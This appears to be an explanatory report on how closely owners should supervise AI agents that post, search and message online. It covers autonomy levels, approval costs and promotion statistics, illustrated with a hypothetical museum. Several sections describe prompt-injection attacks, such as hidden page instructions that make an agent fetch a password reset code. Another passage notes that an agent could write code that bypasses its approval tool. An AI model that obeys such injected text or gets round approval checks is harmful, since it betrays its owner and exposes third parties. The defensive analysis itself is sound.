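# Graded autonomy for AI agents that post, search and message online

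## What can an AI agent do online, and how closely can a person supervise it?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, sending messages or publishing posts. A chatbot writes a reply for a person to use, while an agent can also log in to an account, post the reply, read the responses and post again. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it running, gives it accounts and can stop it.

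Graded autonomy means that an AI agent's owner chooses one of several levels of supervision for each kind of action and can change it later. The same software can run with its owner approving every post, or overnight with nobody watching. Much of the best evidence on supervision comes from agents that write computer code, so applying it to posting agents requires some care.

### How an agent acts

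Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained system that produces text, including the choice of what to do next. The harness is the instructions and guardrails around the model. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as a mailbox, a search engine or a social media account. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and websites it can reach.

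An AI agent's software and model work together in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and holds that every AI agent is built around the same one. The software assembles a prompt, a text that contains the owner's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the owner or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

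Suppose a visitor asks a museum's account about wheelchair access. The model requests a search of the museum's website, and the software runs the search and adds the page to the prompt. The model then requests a reply with a particular wording, and the posting tool sends it. The model only produces requests and never accesses the internet itself. Ordinary software carries out the requests, so it can also hold them until a person agrees.

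Some limits are only instructions in the model's prompt. In Codex, Bolin explains, the software adds a message to the prompt with instructions on when to ask the user for permission. Codex also runs the model's commands to the computer inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits, and a tool for posting to a social network may well be one of these. An owner therefore needs to know whether "ask first" is an instruction that the model usually follows or a limit that the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

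### What it can do, and how it gets in

Online actions differ in who notices them and how fully the owner can undo them. Reading and searching mostly don't affect other people. A private message reaches a particular person, who may act on it within minutes. A public post reaches strangers under the owner's name, and screenshots of it can remain after it is deleted. Purchases and account changes alter what the owner has or owes, and a changed password can determine who controls the account afterward.

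An agent needs access to post, search or message online, and a password gives it the broadest access. An agent logged in as the owner through a web browser can do nearly everything the owner can do on that site. App permissions are narrower. The owner authorizes the platform to let a program do certain things, such as read comments, and can withdraw that permission without changing the password. A programming interface (API) lets other software send a service commands directly, without using a screen or mouse. The program usually identifies itself with a key, which works much like a password and needs the same protection.

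Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agent products and found all of these routes in use. The five browser agents click, type and move between pages. Eight of the 13 products for business workflows act through connectors to customer databases. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025 and did not test how the products behave, so their counts reflect what companies had documented.

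An agent's access also determines what an attacker can do with it. Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one email tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. A vulnerable model might comply, because the loop puts the owner's request and the stranger's email into the same prompt, and the model has to distinguish instructions from text it should only read.

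Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but it offers no guarantee. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents. In 2025, security researchers showed that one of them, Perplexity's Comet, could run hidden instructions on a web page as commands, and that specially made web addresses could extract data from connected services. Attackers can easily reach an account that answers the public, because anyone who can leave a comment can put text in front of the model. Giving an agent permission to read is riskier when it also has permission to send.

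### Approval, monitoring and audit

A person can supervise an agent through approval, monitoring or audit. Approval means consenting to an action before it takes effect. Monitoring means watching the agent while it acts, with the power to interrupt it. Audit means checking all or a sample of its actions after they have taken effect. If the person is asleep, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, but an agent that is only monitored or audited carries on.

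A person can approve an agent's actions one at a time or approve a whole plan. In Anthropic's consumer apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, also has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the entire plan before work begins. This reduces the number of approval prompts, which users sometimes ignore. Approving a plan would be less useful for an agent that posts, because a plan to answer Monday's comments does not include the text of the replies, and the problem with a bad reply is usually its wording.

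To monitor an agent, a person needs a way to watch it and a way to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found a live "watch mode" in five of the 30 products and a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20. Four products that run on their own had no documented stop control, and some business platforms only let a person stop every agent at once. Auditing an agent requires a record of what it did. Ten products give detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six more show only a summary of the model's reasoning. For a posting agent, the record should include what the agent read as well as what it posted. Otherwise an auditor who finds a strange reply cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

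### The five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort these arrangements into five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. The term is ambiguous on a social media account, because a visitor who asks a question is also making a request. In the example below, the owner supervises the agent.

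Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. A hypothetical small museum is a better example for posting. Its only publicity officer uses an agent to find news, draft posts and answer visitors. The model, tools and account stay the same at every level.

At **Level 1**, the owner is the operator. She does the planning, and the agent acts only when she asks it to or approves its suggestion, so she sees everything it does. The agent avoids making choices that depend on her preferences. For example, the publicity officer decides to post about a restored loom, asks the agent for recent news on textile history, picks an item and requests a draft. She rewrites the draft and publishes it. When visitors write, she reads their messages and may ask the agent to suggest an answer.

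**At level 2, the owner is a collaborator.** The owner and the agent both plan and carry out work, and control can pass between them at any point, so both need to see the work's progress. The officer and the agent share one calendar of the week's posts, which the agent drafted and she edited. She writes the announcement of a donor's death herself and lets the agent answer questions about opening hours. Some replies now go out while she is busy, but she can edit any draft or take over a conversation partway through.

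**At Level 3, the owner is a consultant.** The agent takes the initiative over longer periods and asks the owner for expertise and preferences. She may no longer be able to edit its work directly, only to ask for changes or pause it. For example, the agent plans the month's posts and asks the museum's officer which of two exhibitions should come first and whether the museum wants to comment on the town council's budget. The officer answers, and may also ask for a less jolly tone. She mainly sees the questions the agent raises, so she may miss a questionable reply that it didn't ask her about.

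At **level 4**, the owner acts as an approver. The agent involves her only when it is stuck, needs a password or key, or wants to take an action consequential enough to need her consent. She can list such actions beforehand, such as any spending or any post that names a living person. She then gets a finished post on her phone to approve or reject. By that point the agent has already decided what the post should achieve, which it would have asked her about at level 3. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential. For example, it might publish a flippant reply about a war memorial without asking her because the reply matches nothing on her list.

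**At Level 5, the owner is an observer.** The agent makes every decision, and the owner has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The officer cannot approve a reply or steer the next one. If the agent gives a school the wrong date at two in the morning, she can read about it at nine and shut the agent down. She can also log in to the platform and delete the reply, because the museum still holds the account, but that does not correct the agent. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps. They see a case for it where human intervention would make the result worse, or where a closed environment keeps the agent's errors from reaching the outside world, which a public account does not do.

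Two of the level names are easy to misread. An owner who approves every post is at level 1, not level 4, because the level 4 "approver" sees only the exceptions. The "consultant" in this five-level scheme is the human, and the agent does most of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also presents a rival scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the consultant is the AI and takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it.

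### Why autonomy is a separate choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can decide how often an agent must stop for a person, even when the agent's capability and surroundings are fixed. They therefore reject the idea that agents move up the levels simply because their models improve. For example, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

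They also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its range of tools, which they treat as part of its "agency", or capacity to act on an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with a browser and many other tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The museum can therefore limit what its agent can do by removing its permission to send private messages, or limit only what it can do alone by requiring consent before each message.

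Real products give the argument some support, since using a browser evidently does not determine an agent's level. In 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser, at level 2. Staufer and colleagues placed Comet, which also works through a browser, at levels 4 to 5 because it gives the user no way to take part once a task is under way. The comparison is rough because the two products differ in more than their supervision. Kevin Feng also co-wrote both works, so the second is not an independent check on the scheme.

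The separation is harder to maintain when measuring autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it lacks the skill or because its developer built it to stop and ask. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so somebody would have to read the logs. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates capping the level at which an agent may run.

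A better model may give the museum a reason to reconsider how closely it supervises the agent, but installing one does not by itself determine the right amount of supervision. The level of autonomy alone does not determine the risk either. Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar for an agent that earns money entirely on its own and one that needs a single easy approval to do so.

### One agent, several levels

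Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the history of these scales from this work through the levels of driving automation to newer scales for AI, and uses the five user roles in its own ratings.

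The four functions describe the museum's agent well. It can gather local news and judge which items concern the museum without supervision, while the publicity officer decides what to post and publishes it. Calling the agent "level 2" or "level 4" would hide this division of work.

Commercial products also mix levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, with approval required for sensitive steps such as a checkout. HubSpot's business agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs them, and at level 5 once an event such as a database change triggers them automatically. The museum might arrange things as follows, though which actions should wait for a person is a separate question.

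| What the agent does | Level | What the publicity officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for news, reads comments | 5, observer | Looks at the log if something seems odd |
| Answers questions about hours and tickets | 4, approver | Steps in when the agent finds no answer or meets a case on her list |
| Writes posts about exhibitions | 2, collaborator | Edits the shared drafts and writes some posts herself |
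| Replies to complaints and journalists | 1, operator | Decides what to say, asks for wording, sends it herself |
| Buys advertising, changes account settings | 1, operator | Gives the instruction and confirms each step |

Actions in one row can affect those in another. Text that the agent reads at level 5, the least supervised level, goes into the prompt from which it writes ticket answers at level 4, so a hostile comment can affect those answers. Tight control over advertising does not prevent this. The officer has to look at the most lightly supervised action that sends anything out and consider how a stranger could exploit it.

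Mixed levels of autonomy also make it harder for people to predict what an agent will do with a request. Staufer and colleagues observe that ChatGPT Agent uses one chat window for everything from answering questions to acting on websites, and users may not foresee which requests will have real-world consequences. The museum's officer could have the same problem if she asked an agent to "sort out" the comments under a post, because it might either summarize them for her or publish forty replies.

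## Which online actions should wait for a person's approval?

Asking first could prevent an agent from publishing forty replies when its owner wanted a summary, but an owner who has to approve everything, including each search and each page the agent opens, gains little from having an agent. She therefore has to choose which actions wait for her approval. That choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how many people see it, whether it can hurt somebody who never agreed to deal with an agent, whose name the agent acts under, and how soon someone would notice an error.

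### What makes an online action risky

Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can move one it booked wrongly, with an agent that emails people outside the organisation. IMDA adds that actions become hard to reverse when they create obligations. If the museum's agent promises a school a free visit, the museum may still owe the school that visit even after deleting the message.

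A private message isn't always safer than a public reply, because a larger audience increases both the harm from an error and the chance that someone will point it out. Someone may correct a wrong ticket price in a public reply within minutes, while the same error in a private message can go unnoticed until a family arrives at the ticket desk.

The people who appear in the museum's posts did not make the choice to use an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to phone conversations and social media, which could publish intimate information without the consent of the people involved. A cheerful post about a volunteer's return from sick leave would also reveal personal information without consent, though on a smaller scale.

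The name on a post affects how readers act on it. They will plan a trip around what the museum's account tells them, and a post in the director's own name can commit her to an opinion she doesn't hold. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with the same access as its user could impersonate that user on social media without setting off any warning system.

Finally, an agent can repeat an error many times before anyone notices it. If it sends 20 replies an hour with the wrong closing date, it can mislead 140 people in seven hours overnight.

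### Why deleting a post does not undo it

When an owner deletes a post, the platform stops showing it, but copies may remain in screenshots, followers' notifications and emails, search engines, and archives. Some readers have already acted on the post, and the deletion doesn't notify them.

Deleting a post can make it harder to correct, because earlier readers might have returned to it and seen the correction. If a post gives a wrong date, a visible correction under it will probably help more people than deletion. If a post reveals somebody's illness, the owner should delete it quickly to limit the spread, although she can't make people forget it. When deciding what needs approval, she should treat a public post as permanent even if the platform has a delete button.

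### Why searching is not harmless

A search can reveal private information even though it changes nothing on anyone's account, because the company that runs the search engine receives the query. If the museum's agent reads a donor's email about her divorce and then searches for her name with "divorce settlement", it has told an outside company something she wrote in confidence. Any website the agent opens also receives the exact address the agent requested, and an attacker can try to get the agent to include private data in that address.

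Pages returned by a search can contain injected instructions, just as emails can. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of an agent that, while looking for a restaurant, encounters a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model behind that product, using its visual browser, ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of test cases drawn from attacks that testers had found. It resisted in only 67% of cases where the attack required it to fetch sensitive information. These tests left out OpenAI's monitors, filters and confirmation steps, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, so the results don't show how well current agents resist such attacks.

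Having a person approve the search query would not have stopped the restaurant attack, because "Italian restaurant for eight" looks harmless and the danger is on a page nobody has read yet. A person has a much better chance of stopping the agent when it tries to send the code. The owner can also disconnect the mailbox before the search, and OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps a task needs.

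### When approval is worth its cost

A short calculation can help an owner decide. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets an action wrong, *L* the loss if it does, *q* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses cause a loss, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*), but the owner also pays *c*. The difference between the two losses is *p* × *L* × *q*, so approval pays when:

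*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

If 1% of the museum's public replies contain an error, an error costs an average of $500 in refunds, staff time and lost goodwill, and the officer catches 80% of errors, then approval saves 0.01 × $500 × 0.8 = $4 per reply. If her time costs $30 an hour and she spends a minute on each reply, the review costs $0.50, so she should do it. If a bad search costs only $1, because the agent wastes a little time and searches again, then at the same rates approval saves 0.01 × $1 × 0.8 = $0.008 per search and still costs $0.50.

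These numbers are invented, but the decision doesn't require precise ones. With the same error rate, reviewer and review cost, approval breaks even when a bad reply costs $62.50. The officer only needs to know whether a bad reply costs clearly more than about $60, not whether it costs $300 or $700. If she is confident that it costs $500, approval stays worthwhile until the agent makes fewer than one error in 800 replies. An owner can estimate *p* from the agent's record, but has to check rather than assume that *q* is as high as 0.8.

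*L* should include only the damage that a later correction could not repair. A bad draft in a shared folder does almost no damage, because the officer can fix it the next day. Review can also take more time as output grows. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 software developers, which associated AI use with 98% more completed code changes and a 91% increase in review time. That evidence comes from coding, but posts can pile up in the same way when an agent drafts more of them for people to review. Delay also matters more for some replies than others. If a visitor asks at three o'clock whether the museum closes at four, an answer approved the next morning comes too late to help.

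### Where the calculation fails

The rule uses an average loss, which is misleading when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose 99 of every 100 bad replies cost $10 each, and the hundredth falsely accuses a named dealer of selling stolen art and costs $49,010. The average is $500, but there is roughly a four-in-five chance that the museum's first twenty errors would all be $10 ones. Based on those errors, the museum would set *L* at $10, calculate that approval saves eight cents per reply and stop checking. A small museum also might not survive the expensive error, so it has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

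Owners also tend to count only their own losses. Suppose a reply reveals that a named visitor uses a wheelchair because of a particular disease. The museum's apology costs it $20 in staff time, while the visitor would value the harm to her at $5,000. With the earlier values for *p* and *q*, approval saves the museum 16 cents, which is less than the 50 cents it costs. If the officer also counts the loss to the visitor, who has no say in the decision, approval saves about $40 and is worth requiring.

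Approval saves more when it stops an error that the agent would otherwise repeat. An error rate of 1% could mean ten unrelated slips in a thousand replies, or one wrong fact repeated ten times. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads a supply-chain system to order too much or too little stock in later steps. If a wrong closing date costs $5 per misled visitor, approving a single reply saves four cents on average. But if the agent would otherwise repeat the date to 200 people, catching it the first time prevents $1,000 of damage, and the expected saving rises to $8. The officer can get most of that benefit by approving the page of facts the agent answers from, and doing so again whenever it changes. Checking all 200 replies would help less, because if she doesn't know the right date, she will probably approve every one.

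Attackers make *p* unreliable because they choose what the agent reads. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in an autonomous mode, new defences cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). At that rate, an agent that makes errors on 1% of ordinary comments could still fail on about one in nine comments written to hijack it.

### What current products ask about

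Agent developers have set their own rules for which actions should wait for approval. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in its August 2025 pilot, prompted users before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. That rule explicitly covers posting and fits the museum well.

Claude in Chrome worked differently by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before each action. In automatic mode, it checks its own actions for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user "when needed". In the third mode, it never pauses and nothing automatically checks its actions. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* explains that the side panel starts in automatic mode, and advises users to confirm before the agent handles sensitive or high-risk tasks. An owner who wants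 to approve every post should therefore choose manual mode. In automatic mode, she relies on a model to recognise a risky reply, and it may not classify a tactless joke as unsafe.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considered an underestimate. The rate was 99.9% for high-stakes communications and 100% for financial transactions. The overall rate would matter more to the owner of a posting agent, since most replies to visitors are not high-stakes. If the agent asks only 91% of the time, the $4 that approval saved on each reply falls to $3.64. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, the product also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation.

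| Product | Sending a message | Posting publicly | Buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 pilot | Asks if the message shares personal data | Asks | Asks |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode (2026 default) | Checks the action itself, and may proceed, block it or ask | The same | The same, and asks before opening a financial site |
| Claude in Chrome, manual mode (2026) | Asks | Asks | Asks |
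| ChatGPT agent, 2025 (withdrawn) | Asks before sending an email | Asks, under the general rule on outside effects | Asks before completing a purchase |

These are the developers' descriptions of what should happen. An agent that has learned to ask for approval can still fail to do so, so IMDA recommends that organisations enforce approval in the surrounding software where they can. Even reading the web can require approval. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, by default reads local files freely but asks before making a network request.

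### Singapore's framework

Singapore announced the first version of its framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations in any industry that build or use agents.

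IMDA separates the factors that affect the size of a loss (*L*) from those that affect its likelihood (*p*). The size depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent has access to sensitive data and outside systems, how much it can change, and whether anyone can reverse the change. The likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to outside systems, which any posting agent needs, affects both size and likelihood because it lets the agent do damage elsewhere and exposes it to attackers.

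The framework recommends approval before high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything the user has chosen to restrict. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Read literally, the last example means that every reply to a visitor should wait for approval. But IMDA also holds that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk to accept. It is firmer that the software should refuse an action by default when the reviewer is unreachable, so a museum that followed this advice would publish fewer replies at night.

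In an account included in IMDA, the automation company Dayos says it scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review at each step was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Staff audit a sample of the automated work biweekly, which is acceptable because they can reverse every action in it. A reply about opening hours doesn't fit this scheme well. It is as minor as a password reset, but if the hours are wrong, an audit might find the mistake only after the visitor had made the trip.

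Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has an agent that answers questions from the public. Its employees check the questions before they reach the agent, which gives them a chance to remove attacks, such as injected text, and attempts to extract secrets. This doesn't stop the agent from answering an honest question wrongly, so the museum would still need some check on outgoing answers.

### Should some agents never run alone?

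Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, regardless of an owner's calculation, because the risks to people increase as users cede control. Errors can compound, individually safe actions can combine into a harmful one, and an agent may find a way around a guardrail. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. They see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risk.

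However, they would rule out less than their title suggests. They define a "fully autonomous" agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. An agent that posts all night through one fixed posting tool would therefore not be fully autonomous by their definition, although Feng and colleagues would place it at level 5. An agent that asks before every post could still be fully autonomous if it can also write and run unrestricted code.

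An agent that can run unrestricted code and has access to the account's key could write a small program that posts directly to the platform, bypassing the tool that asks for approval. The argument for a ceiling therefore supports keeping the key away from any code the agent writes, but it helps an owner much less in deciding which posts should wait.

Others object to rules that require approval of every action. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). In its study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, new users approved actions one at a time and interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns, while experienced users let it run and interrupted in roughly 9%. Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and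 intervene effectively. Gomes and McPeak go further in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Cursor, another maker of coding agents. They argue that frequent approval requests create a safety problem because people stop reading them carefully.

Both companies sell agents that are more useful when they stop less often, so the evidence deserves a close look. The interruption rates show that experienced users stay involved, but not that they catch more errors. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

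The argument is also weaker for posting than for coding. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's data were irreversible, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study. If a person had to approve every action, more than 99% of the approvals would be for actions that could be undone. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example of an irreversible action, and sending those is a posting agent's job. The agent may read fifty pages before it writes one reply, so its owner can let it read without approval and review only the reply. Intervening later is also less useful for posting, because people may have already read a bad reply by the time someone interrupts the agent, whereas a programmer can often restore the previous version of a file.

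The objection to constant approval is much stronger when there are many replies. At a minute each, 400 replies a day would take the officer six hours and forty minutes, and she would probably not read the last hundred carefully. Passi and Singh describe the same difficulty in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Reviewing every action removes much of an agent's value, but an approval button gives only the appearance of supervision if the reviewer lacks the time or information to use it. The reviewer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she could not prevent. Passi and Singh want designers to choose carefully where an agent should stop for approval.

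Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, take a position between the two camps. They accept full autonomy as a goal, with people overseeing policy rather than individual actions, but would grant it only after the agent has shown at each earlier stage that it is safe and predictable. They base this staged approach on the development of self-driving cars and don't test it on agents that post online.

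These arguments favour letting the museum's agent send routine answers drawn from a page of facts that the officer has approved. Posts that name a person, make a promise or take a public position should still wait for her approval. If there are more of those than she can read properly, the agent should publish fewer.

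## How much good work justifies less supervision?

An owner who at first lets an agent answer only routine questions without review may want to give it more freedom once it has a good record. Promotion means moving an agent to less supervision for one kind of action, and demotion means moving it back to more. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes giving an agent more autonomy in stages as it proves reliable, using an agent that answers customers' emails as an example. It doesn't specify how many good emails each stage requires, so the owner still has to decide. A short calculation gives a minimum, which is often larger than people expect.

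### What a clean record proves

Suppose the museum's publicity officer checks *n* of the agent's posts and finds no serious error. Let *p* be the agent's true rate of serious errors, and assume for now that every post carries the same risk and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a single post is fine is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A bad agent can have a lucky run, so the officer can't rule out a high error rate completely. But she can work out how high the rate would have to be for a run this good to happen only 5% of the time:

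(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the equation becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications. The paper also notes that a complication absent from one series can still happen to a later patient.

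If the museum's agent posts 20 times a day, it takes 15 days to produce 300 posts. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad posts is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, the agent would still publish a bad post every five days on average.

| Clean posts | Time at 20 posts a day | Upper bound on the error rate | At that rate, one bad post every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 days | 1 in 100 | 5 days |
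| 2,400 | 4 months | 1 in 800 | 40 days |
| 30,000 | just over 4 years | 1 in 10,000 | 500 days |

The middle row matches the break-even point for approving a $500 error, one error in 800 replies. Four months of checked replies is a realistic trial. The last row matches the earlier example of a false accusation against an art dealer, which occurred once in 10,000 replies. The museum would need more than four years of clean replies to show that such an error is at least that rare, and it would almost certainly have changed the agent's model by then. A good track record can therefore justify less review of common, cheap mistakes, but it can't show that a small museum is safe from a very rare and ruinous one. Posts that name a person should still need approval, however good the record is.

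A record with one serious error is still useful. If the officer finds one such error in 300 posts, the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

The upper bound is also a cautious figure, so it can mislead when used in a cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about estimating the rate of an event that hasn't happened yet, and recommends combining the record with a prior, an estimate of the rate based on what people knew beforehand. Priors meant to represent complete ignorance are a poor substitute because they can give conflicting estimates. After 300 clean posts, one common prior of this kind gives an average estimate of about 1 error in 300, while another gives 1 in 600. The officer would reach her break-even point after about 800 clean posts with the first and 400 with the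 second, compared with 2,400 using the upper bound.

Data such as the error rate of a similar agent at another museum would improve her estimate. She can reasonably use her best estimate for mistakes the museum could recover from, but she has good reason to use the upper bound, and wait longer before reducing supervision, when a mistake could close the museum.

### Which posts count toward the record

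The calculation assumes that the officer would have noticed every error. If she catches only a share *q* of them, a clean record limits the rate of errors she would catch, which is *p* × *q*. The bound on the true error rate is then:

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *q*)

If she catches half of all errors, the bound after 300 apparently clean posts is 2% instead of 1%. With the 80% catch rate used earlier, the bound is 1.25%, and she needs 3,000 posts rather than 2,400 to bring it down to 1 in 800. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on treatment harms, advises that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

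A post that nobody checked adds nothing to *n*, even if nobody complained about it. On X, volunteers write corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and other users rate the notes. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found that users had not yet rated well over three-quarters of recent notes, whether people or AI bots had written them. A bot's owner who counted every unrated note as a success would greatly overstate the bot's record.

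Posts also need to be reasonably independent, which they are not if they draw on the same page of facts. If the officer updates that page each morning, 15 days of clean posts may provide only 15 independent tests, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 18% bad days. A record covering several months and many different questions is much stronger evidence than the same number of posts from a busy fortnight.

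Owners can also overestimate an agent if they restart the count after each error. Suppose the museum requires 300 correct posts in a row. An agent that gets 1% of its posts wrong will eventually pass by luck, after about 1,900 posts on average, or a little over three months. The officer should therefore judge the whole record, including the errors before the successful run. A fresh count is reasonable if she found and fixed the cause of an error, because the agent has changed since the older posts.

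### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when an agent has earned more autonomy. Weber and Taneja both work at Pheo, which is developing the system they describe. They point out that scales such as Feng and colleagues' five levels describe degrees of autonomy but don't specify what evidence is needed to move an agent between them.

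Their agent has a separate status for each skill. It first observes a professional at work and produces nothing. After a person authorises the next step, it writes drafts in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next tier, L1, its drafts can go out once a person approves them. At L2 it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. L2 is much closer to level 4 of the five-level scheme than to level 2, which makes the names confusing.

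After the observation stage, the same rule governs every promotion. It relies on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changed or rejected. The system calculates this rate for separate windows, each containing the same number of consecutive outputs. An agent moves up one tier for a skill if it meets these conditions:

1. Its correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
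2. The latest rate is also at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the owner has a validated program for scoring quality, a required share of the latest outputs reaches a minimum score.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system demotes a skill automatically if its correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if the requests become too unlike those the agent has handled before. To regain its tier, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Making promotion harder than demotion is sensible for an account that answers the public, because a mistaken promotion lets bad replies reach visitors, while an unnecessary demotion gives the officer some extra reading.

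Weber and Taneja choose the three-window gap but leave the window size and thresholds to the owner. Suppose the museum uses windows of 100 ticket answers and a threshold of 5%. The officer corrects 12 answers in the first window, 9 in the second, 6 in the third and 4 in the fourth. The fourth window's 4% is below both the first window's 12% and the 5% threshold, so the agent qualifies if it passes any quality scorer and the officer agrees.

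### Where the promotion rule can fail

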